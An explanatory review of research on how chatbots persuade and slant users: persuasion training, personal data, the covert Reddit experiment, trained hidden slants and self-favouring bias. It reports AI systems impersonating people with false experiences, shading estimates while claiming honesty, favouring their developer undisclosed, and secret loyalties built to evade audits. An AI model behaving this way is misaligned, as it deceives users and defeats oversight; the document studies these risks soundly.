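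Agreement pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, so it strengthens opposite beliefs in different people and doesn't let the company choose what they believe. Batista and Griffiths proved mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from whatever the user currently thinks, individual users grow more certain, but the average belief across many users stays the same. For example, if a supplement seller's customers were evenly divided about whether the supplement was safe, a chatbot like this would make them more certain but leave them evenly divided.

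To push users towards a particular belief, the seller would have to make its assistant agree selectively. The assistant could correct users' mistakes on every other subject and agree with them only when they suggest that the supplement is safe. A general test for sycophancy might miss this. In Chandra and colleagues' model, if the bot panders only when the user voices the falsehood and is otherwise impartial, more than nine in ten users would become certain of the falsehood, instead of half, by direct calculation.

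Real users' beliefs would probably be harder to change, and none of the experiments described here tested selective agreement on people. Selective agreement also depends on the user raising the idea. A customer convinced that the supplement is dangerous would rarely say anything useful for the assistant to agree with, so the seller would need a model that makes its own arguments.

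## How much do persuasion training and personal data add?

Besides instructing its assistant to argue for something, a company can train it on conversations that changed people's minds and give it information about each user. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the training and the personal information each add. Their three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and an automated fact-checker rated 466,769 of their claims.

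Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Few of the statements are objectively true or false, so the results show persuasion but don't establish distortion. The fact-checks come closer to measuring distortion because they show how much of the persuasion relied on false claims.

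### Imitation and selection

The researchers compared two kinds of persuasion training. For imitation, they trained models to respond in the same way as in 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For selection, they used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, based on GPT-4o, to predict from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the person's belief. The persuading model, which selection did not change, then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

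The team tried both methods, selection and imitation, separately and together on two Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download and modify. Without persuasion training, the models moved people by 7.3 points. Selection added 2.32 points. Imitation added 0.26, which chance could explain, and combining the two had no clear added benefit.

One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the person was already wavering. A model that imitates only successful conversations may copy features that had nothing to do with their success. A reward model also learns from conversations that changed little, so it has a better chance of learning what makes a conversation persuasive.

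### What a gain of 51% means in points

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports in its summary that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. These are relative increases in fairly small effects. In the paper's 2025 preprint, the smaller Llama model moved people by about 6 points without selection and about 9 with it. That matches the 51% figure, so the largest gain from training is about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who started at 50 would end at about 59 instead of 56.

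The table converts the main results in the same way. The percentages other than 51% and 27% follow from the paper's figures in points.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, smaller Llama model | about 6 | about 3 | 51% |
| Selection, both Llama models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Selection, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
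| Ten times the computing power in first training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

Selection helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 much less than it helped the Llama models. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's draft replies are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think selection could work better than it did here, because the reward model only compared replies written under the same instructions.

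Selection therefore helps most with the models that developers control least. It made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer doesn't have to get past a commercial developer's safeguards.

A model can also become more persuasive without the deployer training it to persuade. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in OpenAI's post-training. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the result doesn't show which part of the post-training was responsible.

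### Why more claims persuade

Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One told it to be as persuasive as possible, and others told it to use a particular technique, such as telling stories. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Two techniques, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than the basic instruction.

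The researchers attribute this to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At 0.3 points each, 15 extra claims would correspond to 4.5 points.

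Across all the conditions, which differed in model, training, instructions and use of personal data, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Among models post-trained by companies, it accounted for 75%. Both figures measure an association. Telling a model to use evidence may also make its answers longer, more confident or better organised, and any of these could contribute to the effect.

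*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly. It compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, elite competitive debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped to choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000.

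The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers made some of the chatbots write at human length and speed. The number of claims these chatbots made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. With these limits, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations.

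This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because people were randomly assigned to talk to a slowed-down chatbot. But the restriction reduced the number of words and the speed of the replies as well as the number of claims. In the researchers' statistical models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Coaching also fits the pattern. It led debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, which would add only about half a point at 0.3 points per claim. The measured gain was 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance.

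Providing more information also worked when people were asked to donate money. In the last experiment of the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave people concrete facts about what donations to Save the Children achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, this increased the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by about 21p on average. Professional fundraisers with experience of raising money for the charity increased it by about 7p.

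### Where the instruction to use facts did not help

The explanation fits some models better than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models either a simple instruction to persuade or the information instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study. Their two experiments involved 19,145 people and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. They counted how many people supported the chatbot's side afterwards, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

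| Model in the second experiment | Simple instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +20.4 | +11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +17.4 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | +15.9 | +13.6 |
| Grok 4 | +10.4 | +13.7 |

The numbers are percentage points of participants, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0–100 scale. Overall, the information instruction gave no advantage. It nearly halved GPT-5's effect, and the gains for Claude and Grok were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

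Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the simple instruction. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already agrees, so this doesn't show that such suggestions persuade people.

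The two research teams measured information differently. One counted claims, and the other rated the prominence of sources and numbers from 1 to 5. The issues may also matter. Americans have heard a great deal about immigration and the minimum wage, so extra facts may be less persuasive on those issues than on the hundreds of less familiar questions in the 2025 study.

In a study of voters published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether facts make AI more persuasive by forbidding it to use them, and concluded that they do. The study covered three elections and 12 models, according to Chen and colleagues. They object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the missing facts might not be the only reason it became less persuasive.

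### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The automated fact-checker in the 2025 study rated 81% of all claims accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too:

- The information instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
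- Selection by the reward model lowered it by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

Imitation did the reverse. It made the Llama models 4.9 points more accurate and no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the chatbot, its training, its instructions and its use of personal data. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%, which is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

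These conditions were close to ideal for the persuader, since the participants had agreed to join a study and spent several minutes discussing politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a much smaller effect when a chatbot covertly worked its arguments into everyday conversations.

Falsehoods may also be more common on one side of a debate than the other. In Lin's study, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing candidates, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. A chatbot could therefore give voters more false information when promoting one candidate than another, even if nobody had told it to lie.

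### Are false claims more persuasive?

The fall in accuracy does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How do AI models persuade?*, its summary of the 2025 study. AISI suggests that a model trying to make many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones, in which case the falsehoods would be a by-product of trying to say more.

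Two results support this reading. First, when the researchers told the larger Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. This test was weak, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Second, across all the conditions, those with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

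Consistent with this, the 2026 study found that true and false claims had about equally strong links to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did. Costello's team likewise found that chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories moved undecided people by similar amounts.

Equal persuasiveness is still a concern for users, because people in the 2026 study could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If false claims don't make an assistant less persuasive, a company that rewards it for changing minds does nothing to encourage accuracy. The assistant could then mislead people without anyone asking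 it to, and the company would notice only if it also measured accuracy.

### Training on simulated listeners

The reward model in the 2025 study learned from tens of thousands of conversations with real people, which are expensive to collect. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses a language model as the listener instead. Training rewards the persuading model for shifting the simulated listener's beliefs during the conversation, as well as for the final outcome. Unlike selection, this training changes the persuading model itself. The training set contained only 1,800 examples.

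A model trained like this learns what works on another model, which may not work on people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) compared the beliefs people reported repeatedly during a conversation with those of simulated listeners. Ordinary language models told to play the listener scored 64 for human-likeness, while a simulated listener that updated its beliefs by the rules of probability scored 81, close to the human reference score of 80. Better simulations could therefore make this kind of training more effective, but the comparison does not test whether a model trained on them would persuade people better.

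### Does it help to know the user?

Advertisers have long hoped to persuade people by tailoring messages to them, a practice called microtargeting. A chatbot can tailor every sentence. The 2025 study tested three ways of doing so:

- The researchers gave the chatbot the person's first rating and written reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included these details along with nine others: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view, and how important they considered the issue.
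- They gave the same information to the reward model, so that it could pick the best reply for that person.

Personal data added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no single method added more than 1 point. The study was large enough to estimate the average gain fairly precisely, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points.

Tailoring only helps if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose an argument about cost moves older people by 9 points and younger people by 8, while an argument about fairness moves older people by 8 and younger people by 9. If the audience is half old and half young, a chatbot that always argues about cost moves people by 8.5 points on average. A chatbot that knows each person's age can choose the better argument and move them by 9, which is only half a point more because each argument works almost equally well on both groups.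 Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that people differ only a little in what persuades them.

### Why other studies reported larger gains

Two well-known studies seem to contradict this. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological traits, such as their personality or moral values. Across seven small studies on products, politics and health, with 1,788 people in total, the tailored messages influenced attitudes and intentions more than untailored ones.

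In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of greater agreement after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents. Starting from even odds, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

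This figure reflects both replacing a human with an AI and adding personal data, so it does not isolate the value of the data. The more relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. After the correction, personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with personal data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, but anything from 49% to 69% would fit the results.

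That range includes the small gain in the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that study's gain of 0.43 points corresponds to an increase of roughly 4% in the odds. The corrected experiment therefore doesn't contradict the larger study, but it was too small to tell a slight gain from a large one.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, scored real political adverts on how well they should appeal to people who are open to new experiences. People rated an advert as more persuasive if its score was close to their own openness. But someone can find an advert persuasive without changing their mind, or approve of it because they already agree. Argyle et al. (2025) did measure attitudes, and found that microtargeted messages were not much more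 persuasive than a single generic one.

| Study | What the AI or advert matched | Format | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views and reasons, sometimes with demographic and political details | Conversation | Same AI without the data | +0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Demographic details | Debate | Same AI without the data | Odds up 48.7%, but not significant |
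| Matz and colleagues | Psychological traits | Written message | Untailored message | More influence on attitudes and intentions |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Political advert | Adverts that matched less well | Rated more persuasive |
| Argyle et al. | Microtargeting | Political message | Generic message | Not much more effective |

The format may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who reads a single message can't tell the writer what they care about, so a profile may be the writer's only clue. In a conversation, people explain their concerns, so even a chatbot without personal data adapts to them. The experiment then measures only what advance knowledge adds. The format can't explain all of the disagreement, because Argyle's team found little benefit from tailoring single messages.

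The type of data could matter too. Knowing someone's age and party may help little in predicting which argument will persuade them, while a personality test may help more. If so, Matz's result and Hackenburg's could both be right. But in a study with few participants, a small effect usually reaches statistical significance only if it is overestimated, so the larger gains may be partly due to chance.

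None of these experiments gave an AI the kind of information that an assistant with stored memories could collect over months, such as a user's debts, illnesses or arguments with a partner. They also tested tailored arguments and messages rather than attempts to target a known weakness, such as anxiety. The best evidence suggests that personal data adds little to ordinary political arguments. However, even a gain of half a point may cost a company almost nothing if it already holds the data.

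### The covert experiment on Reddit

Personal data can also help an AI decide whom to impersonate. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to people, without telling users or asking for their consent.

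The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after it had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit then allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, posted by 33 accounts.

The AI wrote three kinds of replies. Some were generic. Others were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second language model inferred from the user's past posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas. The system also used selection. It produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model compared them and chose one. Public statements about the experiment indicate that the AI was instructed not to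 prioritise ethical considerations.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments, and checked samples of some labels by hand. In 46.1% of comments, the AI referred to someone's identity, such as their age, religion or politics, and in 42.9% it claimed an identity of its own. The claims that upset the forum's members included professional qualifications and personal trauma. In 64.7% of comments, the AI appealed to personal experience. A language model has no such experience, so if the labels are right, these appeals were false whether or not the arguments around them were sound.

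People on the forum rarely argue like this. Earlier studies of other threads there found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that concern about personalisation should cover who appears to be sending a message as well as who receives it. The experiments on personal data did not test the effect of the apparent sender. Participants in the 2025 study, for example, had read a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI. An argument from a supposed fellow veteran or trauma survivor might affect people quite differently.

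The released comments can't show how much anyone's beliefs changed. Nobody rated their opinion before and after reading a reply, so the only sign of an effect is the deltas users awarded, reportedly between 6 and 12 per account. A user can award a delta for a minor concession, and someone who changes their mind may never award one. Other people often replied in the same threads, and the data include no comparison group of posts without an AI reply.

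The archive can't settle the argument about personal data either, because it doesn't record which comments were generic, which used a profile and which came from the model trained on successful comments. Members of the forum also pointed out that the researchers could not verify that the users they were trying to persuade were human.

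## Can a slant be trained into a model and left undisclosed?

In most of the experiments so far, the slant came from an instruction, which an investigator could find and delete. Training can instead put a slant into a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The slant then doesn't appear in the system prompt, and deleting the prompt doesn't remove it.

A slant trained into a model also carries over to the products built on it. If a developer trained a model to play down the side effects of sleep supplements, every pharmacy and health app that built an assistant on it would pass the slant on. The people running those products might know no more about it than their customers.

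A slant trained into a model would be hard to remove, because post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Some products do have separate filters, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the common picture of a neutral core with a removable filter on top.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, censors some subjects even when people run it on their own computers, outside DeepSeek's app. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored and that models from other companies had not flagged as unsafe. Most were on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. In 97% of cases R1 gave a stock reply favourable to China instead of refusing to answer, and a reader new to the subject might take that reply for information.

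### Six models asked to argue and to advise

A slant can be much harder to spot when a model behaves differently depending on the type of request. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask friends how much rent they pay. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI.

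The researchers first made each model choose between two opposing answers, six times per question, and treated the side it chose more often as its own position. The term describes a pattern of answers and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. In fresh conversations, they then made three kinds of request, naming one side each time:

- to write the strongest argument for that side
- to help a user who leaned towards that side think the question through
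- to help a user who leaned towards that side and had to make the decision personally

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that supported the model's own position. Suppose the replies score +3 when the user leans the model's way and −1 when the user leans the other way. Two numbers summarise the pair:

- The model's own influence is the average: (3 + (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1.
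- The user's influence is half the difference: (3 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 2.

A model that always followed the user would score +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and a user influence of 4. A model that always pushed its own position would score +4 both times, which gives an own influence of 4 and a user influence of 0.

All six models could argue either side. When users asked for an argument for one side, the users' influence averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the models' own influence was close to zero. The results were different when users wanted help thinking a question through, as the table shows for public policy.

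| Model | Developer | Model's own influence | User's influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Grok pushed its own position hardest. All six of its replies about student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Claude and Muse usually reached no verdict. Claude and Muse look alike in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. So you can't tell from a model's advice alone whether it has a strong position.

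The models also held back most on policy, and they pushed their own positions hardest on moral dilemmas. When users had to make the decision themselves, the user's influence fell by another half a point on average, while the model's stayed about the same.

Every model could argue either side, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences in advice to training, not ability. The questions have no correct answer and nobody's beliefs were at stake, so the study measured steering in the replies, not distortion. It also used only one English wording for each kind of request, so other wordings might produce different numbers.

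### What the models left unsaid

When users asked for help thinking a question through, 31% of replies criticised only the user's side. In 85% of those one-sided replies, the model didn't state its own view. Claude stated its view in 42% of its one-sided replies, but no other model did so in more than 9%, and Muse never did.

The 85% figure is easy to misread because it includes replies that disagree openly but never present the verdict as the model's own opinion. Grok disclosed a view in only 1% of its critical replies, yet someone who favours cancelling student debt would hardly miss the disagreement in "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale". The reply does not mention that another model might have answered differently.

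Models criticised the user's side in 46% of replies when that side conflicted with their own position, and in 16% when it matched. The two cases were about equally common, so in roughly a quarter of the critical replies (16 ÷ 62) the model was criticising a position it had chosen itself and had no competing view to disclose.

The gap between 46% and 16% is better evidence of steering than the 85%, because it shows that criticism depends on the model's position. A user who sees only one reply may not notice this. For example, Claude's position was that asking friends about their rent is acceptable. It told a user who disagreed, and another who agreed, that it would test their view rather than just confirm it. Each reply would have looked to its user like a fair review of their opinion, but the replies scored +2.0 and +1.5, so both favoured Claude's side.

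### Reading and changing the position inside a model

A model's position can be detectable inside it even when the model follows the user. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Pradhan and colleagues recorded these in Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the three models whose weights are public. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from the activations whether a request matched the model's own position or opposed it.

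On policy questions, Ministral followed users more closely than any other model, and the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Probes trained on one kind of request also worked on the others, and those trained on some subjects worked on the rest.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation steering, adjusting each model's activations as it ran to push them away from the pattern associated with its own position and so change its answers. Qwen's average score moved from +1.29 to −1.76, so its advice switched sides. Ministral's advice also switched sides, but Muse's barely changed.

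Pushing equally hard in a random direction had little effect, so the reversal wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded, but a push half as strong left 96% readable and moved the advice the same way. When the models had to argue an assigned side, steering changed almost nothing, so the position seems to affect advice but not arguments written on request.

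These results cover only three models, and the probe may partly detect something broader than agreement, such as the usual persona of an AI assistant. Steering could also add a slant instead of removing one. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used steering to shift models' political orientation in several languages. An investigator who checked the system prompt and the original weights would find no trace of such a slant, because it exists only while the model runs.

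### A bet about giraffes

A model's values can affect its answers to factual questions as well as its opinions on issues such as student debt. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet under which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In other conversations, the conditions were reversed.

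The researchers set each threshold at the model's median estimate when there was no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause in half of its estimates. Across nine such questions, 58% of GPT-5.6's estimates favoured the good cause, compared with about 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million spots to help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million, then revising the figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimate as honest. Qwen3.6, by contrast, wrote in its reasoning that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

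The second test is closer to a question that someone might really ask. The user was thinking of investing in an AI company and wanted to know the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. Betley and colleagues varied only the company. Compared with its answers when the user named a competitor, Claude gave a lower chance of a crash when the user named Anthropic:

- Claude Opus 4.7: 6.5 percentage points lower
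- Claude Opus 4.8: 3.2 points lower
- Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3 points lower

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no such difference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts were about 1.2 points more pessimistic when the user named Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that it had affected the forecast.

The chance of an industry-wide crash doesn't depend on which company a user has in mind, so at least one of Claude's two average forecasts must be wrong, although nobody knows the correct forecast. Some models treated the question as being about the named company, which would explain part of the difference.

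Another test found selective framing. Users with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer look better. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of replies and mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55%. When the user would be leaving Anthropic, those figures were 15% and 6%.

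Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude, so Claude probably looks worse than it would on independently chosen tests. A model that shows little bias on a test may also have no preference between the outcomes. GPT-5.5 showed no favouritism towards OpenAI in the bubble test, but when asked to pick leisure activities at random, it chose the ones it had rated highly much more often (a correlation of 0.82).

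The bias towards the models' own developers was small, several of the tasks were artificial, and no one measured the effect on users. Bias shows up only across many answers, so the researchers could not tell whether any particular answer was biased.

### What this establishes about deliberate use

Both studies show that training can produce a slant that users don't see. The researchers tested finished models and had no records of the decisions made in building them, so the studies don't show that anyone chose the slant.

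Betley and colleagues suggest that the slant may be a side effect. Developers teach models to weigh some values against a user's instructions, for example by refusing harmful requests, and models may then do the same on questions where they shouldn't. Claude's constitution could have contributed to the bias towards Anthropic, since it discusses the company's mission and calls Claude central to its commercial success. But it also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. That is evidence against a deliberate slant, although a written policy doesn't prove what the training rewarded.

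### Slants that researchers trained on purpose

Deliberate training can slant a model, at least in what it writes. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics. The training answers were factually defensible and never mentioned parties or politicians. The models' answers still shifted politically on subjects the training hadn't covered, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a 100-point scale from right to left, answers on these other subjects moved an average of about 19 points to the right for one version and 17 to the left for the other.

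The models' scores on a standard maths test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a deployer who checked only whether the model still worked well would not have noticed the slant. When the researchers put a few of the same answers in a prompt instead of training the model on them, it shifted almost as much on economics but usually much less on other subjects.

Another version was trained on marketing copy for supplements. Every claim had research behind it, but the copy stressed whatever would sell the product. The trained model became less likely to challenge users who expressed dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59 out of 1, and it endorsed one delusional user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic medication. A seller trying only to improve a sales assistant could therefore make it more dangerous without intending to.

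Such side effects might also expose a slant, but a model can be trained to have a narrower one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained research models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants.

The size of the political shift depends on the model and the test. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics training on Google's Gemma 3, the shifts were only 4 points to the right and 9 to the left. GPT-4.1's answers to an outside set of opinion-survey questions moved much less than its free-form answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changed models' scores on a political questionnaire, but that the political content of the training data made no distinct difference. Questionnaires may miss slants that appear when a model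 writes freely.

A trained slant can pass from one model to another, because developers often train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model wrote. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a teacher to promote an invented brand, and its student promoted the brand too.

Checking a teacher model's text may not prevent a slant from passing to a student model trained on it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher that preferred owls generated only number sequences. Students trained on those sequences named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. The teacher and students were copies of the same model, so the result may not apply to unrelated models.

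### Would a trained slant change people's minds?

None of these training experiments measured people's beliefs. The closest evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved over 10 percentage points further than without that instruction. Without it, the model's usual political leanings had no detectable effect, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter by the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

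The slants that models already have may therefore have little effect on users' opinions in a single political conversation. A developer who wanted to change opinions would probably need a much stronger slant. Small effects could still add up over many conversations, or matter more on subjects where people have no firm opinion, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

Stronger slants do affect users' decisions when a chatbot is instructed to adopt them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Americans to divide a city's spare funds between four services, then discuss the split with a chatbot. After talking to a conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points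 and cut public safety's by 6.6. People who recognised the bias were not clearly less affected.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when a chatbot was told to steer them towards one, far more than when sponsored books only appeared among the options. A model trained to write the same replies would presumably have the same effect, since users see only the replies. No experiment described here has tested this.

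### Could a model have no slant at all?

A developer accused of slanting its model could answer that every model leans some way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* points out that pretraining text reflects its writers' norms and omissions, and that post-training adds the company's preferences, so there is no neutral original to restore. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from political neutrality, which nobody has defined well.

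A model without views might also be undesirable. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, the models that rarely pushed their own position on policy mostly either reinforced what the user already thought, a form of sycophancy, or declined to reach a conclusion. Someone who asks for help with a hard decision may be better served by an adviser who disagrees and explains why.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that allows a model to have views. It defines bias as inconsistency, so a person who hates cats isn't biased against them if they dislike all animals equally. Similarly, a model may criticise religion, but it must treat different religions alike. GPT-5.5 failed one test of this when it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to write a matching attack on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead.

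Phan and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to be more consistent. Its score for even-handed wording across paired political topics rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores were higher than those of any leading model they tested. They used the same list of manipulative techniques for training and scoring, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy that list. The comparison also depends on the assumption that the two topics in each pair deserve equal treatment, which people may dispute. But the result shows that developers can reduce a slant considerably even if they can't remove it.

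The defence is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect neutrality, but it doesn't justify every slant. It is weakest on questions of fact. A model can report that a supplement makes some people groggy without taking a political position, so a developer can't excuse leaving that out by saying that all models have values.

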